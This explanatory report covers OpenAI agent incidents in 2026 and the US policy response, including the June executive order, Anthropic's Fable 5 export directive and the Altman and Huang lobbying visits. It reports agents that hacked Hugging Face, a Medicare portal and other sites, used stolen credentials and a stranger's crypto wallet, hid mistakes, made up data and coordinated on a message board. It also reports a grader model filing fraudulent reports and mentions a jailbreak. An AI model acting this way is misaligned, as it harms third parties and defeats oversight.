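OpenAI stressed that this model was also not meant for release and had received different post-training from Astra. Post-training is the later stage of training that shapes much of how a model behaves, so this model's behavior is only weak evidence about Astra's. But it does show that the prototype was not the only model that would use stolen credentials. Heath reported that Altman had similarly acknowledged to him that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

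The July 28 denial was therefore accurate, but it covered only models that had exploited Hugging Face. It left out what a model related to the upcoming product had done inside OpenAI nine days earlier. It is not known whether Altman told officials about this in private.

### The cases OpenAI disclosed later

In early September, researchers documented another episode of misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents, which had made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, since mid-May. OpenAI had known about it for weeks. The company said it had not disclosed the episode because the misbehaviour was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. It also conceded that it was "past time" to set standards for what it would disclose and when.

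Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune that "voluntary disclosure has its limits". The wiki case is an example, since OpenAI had decided on its own that the public did not need to know.

OpenAI published its first six reports under a new disclosure framework on September 16, and introduced a process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). The framework covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems. The first cases included models that tried to hide mistakes or made up data, according to *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* (Hürriyet Daily News).

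A week later, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed a more serious case, in which an OpenAI agent had hacked a statistics website belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into the Medicare portal, read parts of the site's program files and settings, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. Albanese also said that no personal information was believed to have been accessed, according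 to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026).

The damage was small, and most of the anger concerned the delay. OpenAI had promised on July 28 to keep notifying the owners of affected services directly. Its security team had recorded this breach by August 12, during a review of billions of training and test runs, but the company did not tell the Australian authorities until September 10, four weeks later. In between, it published its technical report on Hugging Face.

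OpenAI emailed the warning to an address where members of the public can report security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, first saw it about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard of the breach a week after that. Kobie (2026) reported in *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* that Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach. The government's nine days were a small part of the delay, since OpenAI sent its email 83 days after the breach.

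Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI had published 19 cases by October 16, the earliest from January and the latest from October 6. Most happened in May or June, and OpenAI found or disclosed them only months later. The four most recently added cases all happened in June, and OpenAI did not know about three of them until August or September.

OpenAI marked two of those four as critical. In one, an agent bypassed the access controls on an unnamed government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, after questioning several times whether this was ethical. The model that graded its work did not consistently object, and marked some answers correct. In the other, an agent looking up public data gained access to internal systems and changed them.

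In a third case, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found the details of someone else's cryptocurrency wallet online during a test on June 26 and made a payment from it. The model had reasoned that the money was "effectively abandoned". The commercial product belongs to the same family.

The known cases are concentrated in May and June. OpenAI says it has since blocked models from the live internet during training and testing, and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing. The concentration might mean that these controls are working, or OpenAI may not have found the more recent cases by mid-October, since it took two or three months to find many of the early ones. The October 6 case also shows a weakness in the new arrangements, because a model that OpenAI used to grade other models tried to submit fraudulent reports of its findings.

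## What did Trump's June order ask for, and what was due on August 1?

President Trump's June order gave federal agencies until August 1 to create a classified way of measuring how well AI models can hack, and to design a framework through which developers could give the government early access to the most capable models. When OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach on July 21, the agencies had eleven days left to finish. No company had to hand over a model by August 1 or any other date, and the agencies did not have to publish what they produced.

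Trump signed the order more than five weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face. At the time, officials worried that hackers would use a model like Anthropic's Mythos against banks, utilities and other critical infrastructure. The testing provisions in Section 3 therefore deal with models that a developer is about to release, which makes them a poor fit for the breach. OpenAI says it never meant to release the research prototype, so the order's early-access provision would not have applied to it.

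### The benchmark and the threshold

Section 3 of the order gives the three departments in charge of testing 60 days to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process". A benchmark is a standard set of tasks for comparing models, such as ExploitGym. The government's benchmark covers only "advanced cyber capabilities", so a model that hacked poorly but could help someone make a biological weapon would not qualify. The order also does not mention testing whether a model stays inside its sandbox, which was the problem in July.

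The agencies also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The NSA's director makes that decision and must consult the White House officials and the director of Homeland Security's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The order does not separately assign anyone to decide whether a particular model has crossed the threshold, though the NSA's director is the obvious candidate. Because the benchmark is classified, developers may be unable to determine whether their own models are covered. The order lets the agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

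The NSA's role followed a dispute within the government. The Commerce Department wanted to keep its lead in testing models, while the intelligence agencies wanted the job for themselves, according to a Washington Post report cited in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had voluntary agreements with several developers, which the administration announced on May 5, according to EY. But its experts did not necessarily have access to classified information or the hacking expertise of the security agencies. The order gave Commerce only a consulting role, although its staff later tested GPT-5.6 that summer.

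### What a developer may do

Under the voluntary framework, a developer may ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer may also work with the government to choose those partners. Early access would let them, for example, fix weaknesses in critical infrastructure before attackers had a similar tool.

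The government must protect any model it receives against leaks, hackers and its own insiders. The Congressional Research Service warned that holding sensitive details of many models in federal systems could attract attackers. It also said a voluntary scheme has gaps if a major developer stays out, if the agencies define covered models too narrowly or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

Under its final clause, Section 3 does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing AI models. Officials therefore cannot use it to make a company wait for permission.

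The clause limits only what officials can do under Section 3, and Section 5 of the order expressly preserves their powers under other laws. The White House fact sheet that accompanied the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), left out the words "in this section", which made the clause look broader than it is. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

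### Counting the days

Trump signed the order on June 2, so its 60-day deadline fell on August 1. The order sets no penalty for missing the deadline and creates no right that anyone could enforce in court, so a company could not have sued over a late framework.

The 30 days of government access come before a model's release to trusted partners, but many accounts get this wrong. WDBO, for example, reported that the government could vet models for up to a month "before their public release". *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the law firm Fenwick, makes the same mistake in its summary but gives the correct sequence further down. It explains there that the public usually gets a model after the partners do, so the total delay can exceed 30 days.

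If a developer gives the government a covered model on September 1 and allows the full 30 days, trusted partners can have it on October 1. If they then use it for 13 days before everyone else, the length of GPT-5.6's limited preview, the public gets it on October 14. Someone who misread the 30 days as the wait before public release would expect it on October 1.

The wait could be longer, because the order doesn't limit the partners' head start or how long the government may take to decide whether a model is covered. It could also be much shorter, because thirty days is the maximum and a developer may offer the government a week or nothing at all.

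### How 90 days became 30

In April, Anthropic released Mythos to 12 American technology and financial firms so they could fix their software before hackers had anything comparable. The model's ability to find unknown flaws alarmed officials, and several agencies spent weeks negotiating an executive order. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, suggested that the government might review AI models as the Food and Drug Administration reviews drugs. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, rebuked him on social media, writing that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

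The draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days before trusted partners received it. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* published the full text. Trump was due to sign the order on Thursday, May 21, with technology executives present, and some were already on their way to Washington when he called off the signing.

"I didn't like certain aspects of it," Trump told reporters, and said he did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reports that he had spoken since the previous evening with his adviser David Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg.

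Sacks reportedly argued that AI companies were already cooperating and that a federal review would slow them down and help China. He also feared that voluntary testing would work as a licence in practice and a later administration could easily make it compulsory. Kahn noted that Sacks had attended briefings on the order earlier that week and had reportedly indicated he would not oppose it.

An industry source also raised practical objections with Axios, asking why the Treasury should lead on software vulnerabilities when CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology normally did, and whether a 90-day review would stop companies from sharing a model with allied governments that wanted to run their own tests. Politico reported another problem: several chief executives could not attend the ceremony.

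Some in the industry and some of Trump's supporters disagreed with the objectors. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated that they favoured the voluntary tests. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, and more than 60 other conservatives had written to the president that week asking the government to go further, by testing and approving powerful models before their release.

Trump signed the revised order in private on June 2. In *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the lobbying firm BGR identified only two notable changes from the draft. The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14. The Commerce Secretary also gained a consulting role that the draft had given directly to the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, who works under the Secretary.

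The shorter window addressed the complaint about delay but did little to ease Sacks's fear that voluntary testing would become compulsory, because the order's licensing clause was unchanged from the May draft. Sean Cooksey, a BGR managing director and former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, thought Sacks had perhaps won the battle over timing but "lost the war".

### Gold Eagle

Other parts of the order were due by July 2, including a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the Treasury had to form with the NSA, CISA and any companies that chose to join. AI models can now find flaws faster than people can repair them, and many organisations scanning the same software may report the same flaw many times. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scanning, check which flaws are real, decide which are most urgent and get the repairs to those who need them.

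The White House (2026) announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, in July and said it was already receiving reports. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said his department was working "hand in hand with the private sector" to protect financial institutions. An official told reporters that Gold Eagle would use closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to look for flaws, according to CyberScoop's *White House details 'Gold Eagle' clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. Earlier that year, the administration had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

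Gold Eagle receives reports through an existing system at Carnegie Mellon University. In August, CISA and the Treasury added software to help sort them (Jamison, 2026, *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). Cybersecurity Dive found that the government had disclosed very little about how the clearinghouse would work. Its funding was also unclear because the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget.

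### Doubts about the word "voluntary"

The order contains no penalty for a developer that refuses to take part and no power to delay a release. Senator Bernie Sanders therefore complained that it was voluntary and did "almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, made the opposite objection. He called the order's voluntary character a "continuing fiction" and expected officials to use it to gain more control over AI. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) quoted both on the day of the signing.

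Several lawyers were closer to Thierer's view. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) described the order as "voluntary in form" but pointed to what it would set up, including the NSA's benchmark and a government-run review period. Hayes and colleagues noted that the government is a major customer for AI, so a developer that refused might lose business. Voluntary terms also tend to end up in government contracts and industry guidance. Some policy analysts worried that a government with a say in who gets early access could use that power against companies that had fallen out of favour.

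All this was speculation in the first week of June, but by the end of the month the administration had intervened in the release of models from both Anthropic and OpenAI.

### The June 12 directive

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards to stop people from using it to hack. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around those safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else, and that they encouraged him to tell Bessent. At least five other companies contacted officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

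The next day, a Friday, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to act. When the company did not withdraw the models, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent it a letter that arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic now needed a licence before it could give any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even someone living in the United States or working for Anthropic. It had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut both models down for everyone.

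Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that an exporter needs a licence for a particular transaction. Commerce often sends these letters to chip companies about specific customers in China. Applying one to every foreigner was unprecedented, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026).

The legal basis was also doubtful. Since 2009 Commerce had advised companies that using software remotely over the internet does not count as an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) noted that Lutnick seemed to assume in his letter that the department already had this power. A legal technology company that used Fable 5 and had staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

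Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Freifeld and Shepardson, who saw a copy of the letter and reported on it in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. Other officials blamed Anthropic's attitude. Sacks alleged that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had dismissed the jailbreak and refused to fix it, Semafor reported in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A senior official told Fox Business that the government had lost trust in the company because of its conduct, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

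Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had exposed only a few minor, known flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. The company did not dispute that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a law that set out a clear and fair process for doing so.

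The public evidence favours Anthropic on the technical question. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked only what ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. More than 80 security executives and experts also signed a letter supporting the company.

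The jailbreak may not have been the only reason. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given about 50 more organisations access to Mythos, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked.

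People close to Anthropic also said the company had told the government about Fable 5 several times before the launch and had worked with officials to test it. One told Axios that the government had not objected, and another told Reuters that it had given its approval. If they are right, Anthropic did roughly what the June order invites developers to do and still had to withdraw the model three days after releasing it.

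On June 26 Lutnick allowed a group of trusted partners to use Mythos 5 again. DW reported that he lifted the remaining restrictions on June 30, after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks proactively. In the meantime, members of Congress had sent Commerce the *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Liccardo's office, asking what distinguished Anthropic's models from others and how developers could tell whether their own models might be restricted next.

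### The GPT-5.6 request

The administration turned to OpenAI before it had finished dealing with Anthropic. On June 25, news broke that it had asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. The request came from the offices of Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model ahead of its launch.

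A source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. Lutnick had discussed the model with Altman the day before, and wanted every relevant part of the government to test and approve it.

OpenAI complied on June 26, giving GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 partners, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). The company wrote that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government, but Altman told his staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", the Miami Herald reported.

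OpenAI accepted the arrangement but objected to it in its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). The company said it did not want this kind of process to become "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users and from the people who defend computer systems. It agreed because it thought this was the surest way to a general release within weeks, while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process under the June order.

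The preview came five weeks before the framework was due and was much like the trusted-partner stage in the order. The main difference was that the government approached OpenAI, whereas the order lets a developer approach the government.

Commerce's AI centre then tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had approved the model's release. A White House official disputed this in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decided when to release their models.

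That account of the June order is accurate, but it fits poorly with Lutnick's wish for approval and with another official's statement to Axios in June that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration. OpenAI had also just seen Anthropic lose two models in an evening. It could legally have refused the request, but had good reason to think Commerce might then send it a letter too.

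GPT-5.6 Sol went on general release on July 9, the day after OpenAI's agents escaped from the sandbox.

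## What did Altman want from senators and the White House?

Altman went to Washington mainly to show officials what OpenAI's next model, Astra, could do, and to get the government to review it quickly under a predictable process. He met senators on July 29 and went to the White House on July 30. He said the Hugging Face breach came up only "a little bit" with the senators.

### When OpenAI planned the trip

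OpenAI announced the trip at a press briefing in Washington on July 21. Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, said Altman would come the following week to brief the administration and lawmakers on a new family of models, including how they would affect work. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Altman to Brief US Officials on Next Wave of AI Models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's story, covers Lehane's views on China, cyber defence and state laws but does not mention the breach.

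OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on the same day as Lehane's briefing. Neither Bloomberg's story nor PYMNTS's summary of it gives the time of the briefing, so it is unclear which came first. Planning for the tour probably began before both. OpenAI's staff had linked their agents to the Hugging Face breach only on July 20, and a company in the first hours of a security emergency is unlikely to have come up with a tour about the future of work.

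Altman also had ordinary reasons to come to Washington that week. The August 1 deadline had been public since June 2, and OpenAI's staff had said in June that he visited at least once a quarter, according to Claims Journal.

By July 28 the breach had affected the agenda. Tolomia reported that Altman would preview the next models, explain how agents were changing productivity, and address lawmakers' concerns about cybersecurity and open-weight models. The meeting with Senator Warner may also have been a late addition. The Next Web wrote that it came together only days after the disclosure, but in the reporting, Warner's spokesperson confirms the plan without saying who proposed it or when.

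### The review Altman wanted

Altman's complaint dated from June, when the administration asked OpenAI to limit the initial release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners. He told staff in a memo that this was "not our preferred long term model" and that OpenAI would work towards "a more sustainable approach for future releases", Axios reported, citing The Information. On July 9, the day of the general release, he said the company had made "many changes" during its talks with the administration, but did not say what they were (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*).

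OpenAI had learned that officials could delay a model for two weeks and have it changed without a published standard for doing either. At the July 21 briefing, Lehane said it was "really important that there is a process in place" to get leading models to cybersecurity specialists, including those in allied countries.

The Next Web, repeating Axios' report, wrote that Altman would push for "speedy approval" of the new model. "Approval" is an odd word, because the June order does not require it and the White House had denied approving GPT-5.6. But when a reporter asked on July 29 when OpenAI would release the model, Altman replied, "Not sure. That's part of what we're here to talk about." OpenAI could legally choose the date itself, but after what happened in June, it was evidently not going to do so without consulting the government.

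OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already given feedback on a draft of the voluntary framework, according to Semafor. Altman told reporters he had seen plans for the tests but declined to elaborate, according to The News International's *OpenAI's Sam Altman to meet Trump officials after Rogue AI agent incident* (2026).

The framework might not be final, because the administration was also considering an independent regulator that would vet models with input from the industry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop one such plan, which resembled a proposal from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis was in Washington to lobby for his proposal the week before Altman arrived.

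The Next Web also expected Altman to promote "teams of agentic AI", or groups of agents that work together. OpenAI had not yet told the public that its agents had organised themselves on a message board during the breach. An official who didn't know this would have lacked the most relevant fact for judging the pitch.

### The visit in June

Altman had made a similar trip eight weeks earlier. On June 3, the day after President Trump signed the June order, he had appointments at the White House and with Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries. OpenAI had arranged that trip before the order came out, Quartz reported.

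Altman praised the order but wanted to keep Congress from going much further. He planned to argue against any law requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a model. He also planned to ask for more money for the Commerce Department's testing, so that it could hire scientists with expertise in cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. ARY News' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026), a Reuters story, noted that federal requirements could hurt the industry's profits if they slowed releases. OpenAI was preparing to file for a stock market listing.

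The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* described Altman's first request as asking for a kind of regulation not to exist and his second as asking for resources. If Congress had agreed to both, the government would have been better at finding dangerous models but no more able to stop them.

In a policy blueprint published on the day of the visit, OpenAI asked for a larger role for Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, more openness about the results of government tests, and oversight of "recursive self improvement", in which AI models help to build better ones. The order had just reduced Commerce to a consulting role in the testing process, so OpenAI was asking the government to change an order that Altman was praising for its balance.

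He also spent nearly an hour with Senator Bernie Sanders, who wanted the public to own half of the big AI companies. Altman had requested the meeting. He told Sanders that he supported some public ownership, but less than 50%, according to Fortune (2026).

By late July, Altman's position on mandatory approval sounded softer. He did not commit to compulsory vetting of frontier models, but said it was important that the federal government could test models with new levels of capability, PYMNTS reported, citing Politico. He was "certainly" in favour of a law on AI cybersecurity guardrails, though he had not discussed specific proposals with lawmakers. The bigger change since June, when he had argued about rules in general, was that he now had a model waiting for review.

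### July 29 on Capitol Hill

On Wednesday, July 29, Altman met senators including Raphael Warnock, a Georgia Democrat, and Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican. The American Bazaar's *Altman meets US lawmakers, discusses new models and security breach incident* (2026) also lists Ohio's other senator, Republican Jon Husted. It mentions a 10-gigawatt data centre that SoftBank's energy division is building in southern Ohio, in a project involving OpenAI and Nvidia. The project would give both Ohio senators a reason to see Altman unrelated to Hugging Face, though the article does not connect it to the meetings.

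Altman told reporters afterwards that they had talked about OpenAI's new model and how to keep Americans "excited about AI". He would not say what the model could do. Asked about the hack, he said he had discussed it "a little bit" with the senators and added, "We've been engaged in a lot of meetings about what's happening there."

He may have meant that OpenAI was dealing with the breach through other channels. The government knew about the breach before he arrived. Michael Kratsios was following it by July 23, according to a Reuters report posted by Ted Lieu's office.

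A reporter asked whether OpenAI might have hacked other systems. "I mean there could be, yeah," Altman said. The reporter then asked whether the company was looking into those systems, and Altman said "Thank you" and moved on, Kanchwala reports in *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'*.

Altman's answer was candid but added little to what OpenAI had acknowledged the day before, that its agents had used accounts on several outside services. OpenAI's review was still under way, so he could have answered yes to the follow-up. His guess was right, since OpenAI later found that an agent had broken into the Australian Medicare portal in June.

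### What he meant by "pacing"

Another reporter asked whether Altman would talk to the administration about slowing AI development. "I wouldn't use the word deceleration," he replied, but said they had discussed the need to "pace it as the models get more capable".

On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking Washington to create international tools for deliberately slowing development if AI starts to advance beyond human control. Altman told reporters that OpenAI researchers had helped shape the letter, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Axios also reported that he had talked with the White House about building such tools, and that he wanted the government, rather than any single company, to control them and decide when to use them.

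Altman and the employees held similar positions. Both wanted the government to have a way to slow AI development, but neither was asking it to do so yet. Altman could easily hold this position while seeking a quick review of Astra, because the government did not yet have a tool that could delay the nearly finished model. It is harder to say how he would respond if the government had such a tool and wanted to use it on OpenAI.

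Semafor's *Altman says he supports AI regulation* (2026) reported that he supported "legislation to slow AI development" and that OpenAI had "changed tack" after the breach. His quoted remarks do not support this. He endorsed legislation on cybersecurity guardrails and had rejected the word "deceleration".

OpenAI had also backed legislation before the breach became public, though the breach may have made Altman more willing to talk about pacing. On July 15, the day before Hugging Face reported the intrusion, Lehane wrote that state laws on frontier models could become the basis of a national standard. PYMNTS listed the main elements of those laws as documented, publicly available risk assessments, reports of serious safety incidents, and independent audits.

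### The meeting with Warner

There is no public confirmation that Altman and Warner met, and no public account of what they said. Warner's spokesperson confirmed the appointment on July 27 without giving an agenda. On July 30, The American Bazaar named the senators Altman had already seen and said he was "scheduled" to meet Warner.

Altman may have met Warner privately, or the meeting may have been postponed or cancelled.

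Warner next acted publicly on August 4, when he and four other Democrats sent a letter questioning the administration about its oversight of new models. Warner's office called the government's responses to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models "haphazard". Altman had similarly complained about unpredictable reviews, but the senators had plenty of their own reasons to raise the issue, so the letter isn't evidence that Altman had talked to them.

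### July 30 at the White House

Altman reportedly met Susie Wiles, Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios during his White House visit on Thursday, July 30, and Howard Lutnick separately. OpenAI confirmed the visit, but its statement, as reported in a Reuters story carried by Hiru News, does not name anyone he saw.

These four hold exactly the posts that the June order tells the departments to consult on the testing process:

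| Official | Role under the June order | Earlier dealings with OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| Susie Wiles, White House chief of staff | Consulted, through the National Cyber Director | One of the officials who drove the order |
| Sean Cairncross, National Cyber Director | Consulted | His office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 |
| Michael Kratsios, science adviser | Consulted | His office joined that request, and he was following the breach |
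| Howard Lutnick, Commerce Secretary | Consulted | Discussed GPT-5.6 with Altman and wanted the government to test and approve it |

Altman would have wanted to see these officials even if the order had never mentioned them, so the match may not mean that he chose them from it. Two of the four had run the offices that delayed his last model, and Lutnick had shown with Anthropic that he could take a model off the market in an evening.

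It is less certain that Altman met Bessent. Semafor's source expected him to, and PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that he had. Bessent is not among the four officials named for the White House visit, but Altman could have met him elsewhere or on another day. The meeting would have been useful because the Treasury is one of the departments that had to design the framework, while the four officials only had to be consulted.

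The NSA's director, who decides how good at hacking a model must be to count as covered, is not on either list. With two days left before the deadline, Altman was probably too late to change much in the framework, but he could still talk to the officials about how they would apply it to Astra.

The day before, on July 29, Trump told reporters in the Oval Office, "We're looking at AI, we're looking at controls." He also said that "Whoever wins with AI is going to win" and that he did not want to restrict developers so much that "we come in second to China."

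The American Bazaar presented the remark as a response to the breach. Trump did not say whether the controls would be the voluntary tests due that Saturday or something stricter. In May he had called off the first version of the June order because of the same worry about China, so an AI company had little reason to expect harsh measures from him. His position also suited Altman, who wanted the government to test new models without delaying their release for long.

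### Accountability or lobbying?

Altman may have come to Washington to answer for the breach. He discussed it with senators and publicly admitted that OpenAI might have hacked other systems. OpenAI also published updates on its investigation on July 28 and 29, shortly before or during his meetings.

On July 31, the day after the White House visit, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to Altman to request a briefing on the breach. They were concerned that OpenAI had "seemingly failed to detect and disrupt this activity in real time". The letter shows that Altman had not satisfied these lawmakers, whose committee deals with this kind of attack. It does not prove that he avoided the subject, because his reported meetings that week were with senators rather than House members.

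Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican from Missouri, said Altman later declined an invitation to testify at a September 30 subcommittee hearing on rogue AI agents, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). The July meetings were private, and Altman could choose how much to say about the breach.

The evidence that Altman came to lobby for a release is stronger. Before the breach became a political problem, Lehane described the trip as a preview of new models. Axios reported afterwards that Altman's "No. 1 topic" with the administration was what Astra could do. On August 1, two days after the White House visit, OpenAI said that an internal version of Astra had produced advances on ten major open problems in mathematics. Those results would also have helped him promote the model in the meetings.

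Besides the release of Astra, Altman wanted a review process that would apply to later models and a national standard passed by Congress. He also talked to the White House about tools that might one day slow OpenAI down. OpenAI would benefit from clear rules even if Astra were delayed, because it would know what requirements the next model had to meet.

The government later reviewed Astra. The process was voluntary, "but we of course did it," Altman said in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), published on September 3, when the model was close to release.

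## Why did Huang meet Warner?

Jensen Huang met Senator Mark Warner on July 28 to argue against restrictions on open-weight models. The Trump administration was considering them because the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Nvidia had started citing the Hugging Face breach as evidence for its position on July 27, but the breach did not prompt the visit.

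Huang also saw Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat from California, where Nvidia has its headquarters. Afterwards he told reporters, "we need open weight for security, we need open weight for safety," according to *Nvidia’s CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times.

Warner said Huang had made a compelling argument. Now that Chinese models like Kimi were out and more American companies were turning to open source, he added, "I'm not sure this is a genie we can put back in the bottle." This was limited support, because Warner doubted that the government could stop the spread of open models but did not say they were safe. Bloomberg did not quote a reply from Schiff.

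Huang's third known meeting was with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, according to a person familiar with the matter. Nvidia would not comment. Lutnick had more power over Nvidia's business than either senator, because his department controls chip exports. Commerce was also working on the framework for reviewing new AI models and investigating whether Chinese companies had obtained advanced American chips. Huang had reason to raise any of these subjects, but there is no public account of what they discussed.

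### Kimi K3 and the threat of restrictions

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, the day Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and made the weights available for download 11 days later. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, as The Standard reported in *US accuses China's Moonshot of stealing from Anthropic's Fable*. It could compete with Anthropic's Fable 5 in some coding tests. Moonshot also charged less, at $15 per million tokens of output (short pieces of text, often parts of words) compared with Anthropic's $50, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (2026).

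Some American companies were already using Chinese models to save money. Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, wrote that switching had cut the company's AI spending nearly in half while its usage kept growing, according to SAN's *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*.

The White House reportedly feared that China could use the models for surveillance and that they could threaten American AI companies. It considered making American companies that used Chinese models guarantee their security and accept liability for any breach. Around July 20, news broke that the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*.

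Officials also accused Moonshot of theft. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, alleged that it had copied Fable 5 through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. According to CTech, he said Moonshot had switched between several ways of accessing American models to avoid detection, and had acquired servers containing Nvidia's GB300 chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned that Chinese companies could face financial sanctions or be added to the Entity List, which restricts access to American technology. Schwartz reported in *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations* that an official described talks about adding Moonshot to the list as preliminary.

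China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but argued that distillation was widespread in both countries, according to a summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*. The American evidence is not public. Fable 5 had been generally available for at most three weeks before Kimi K3 came out, because Anthropic had to withdraw it for much of June. That left Moonshot little time to copy it, although a developer can use distillation late in a model's training.

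If Kratsios was right about the chips, Nvidia's hardware may have helped build the model that caused the alarm. Huang nevertheless defended Chinese open models in an interview with Axios on July 21. "These Chinese models are excellent," he said, and argued that American companies should use them. He called it a "misconception" that the models give China's government a backdoor, since users can download them and set their own guardrails.

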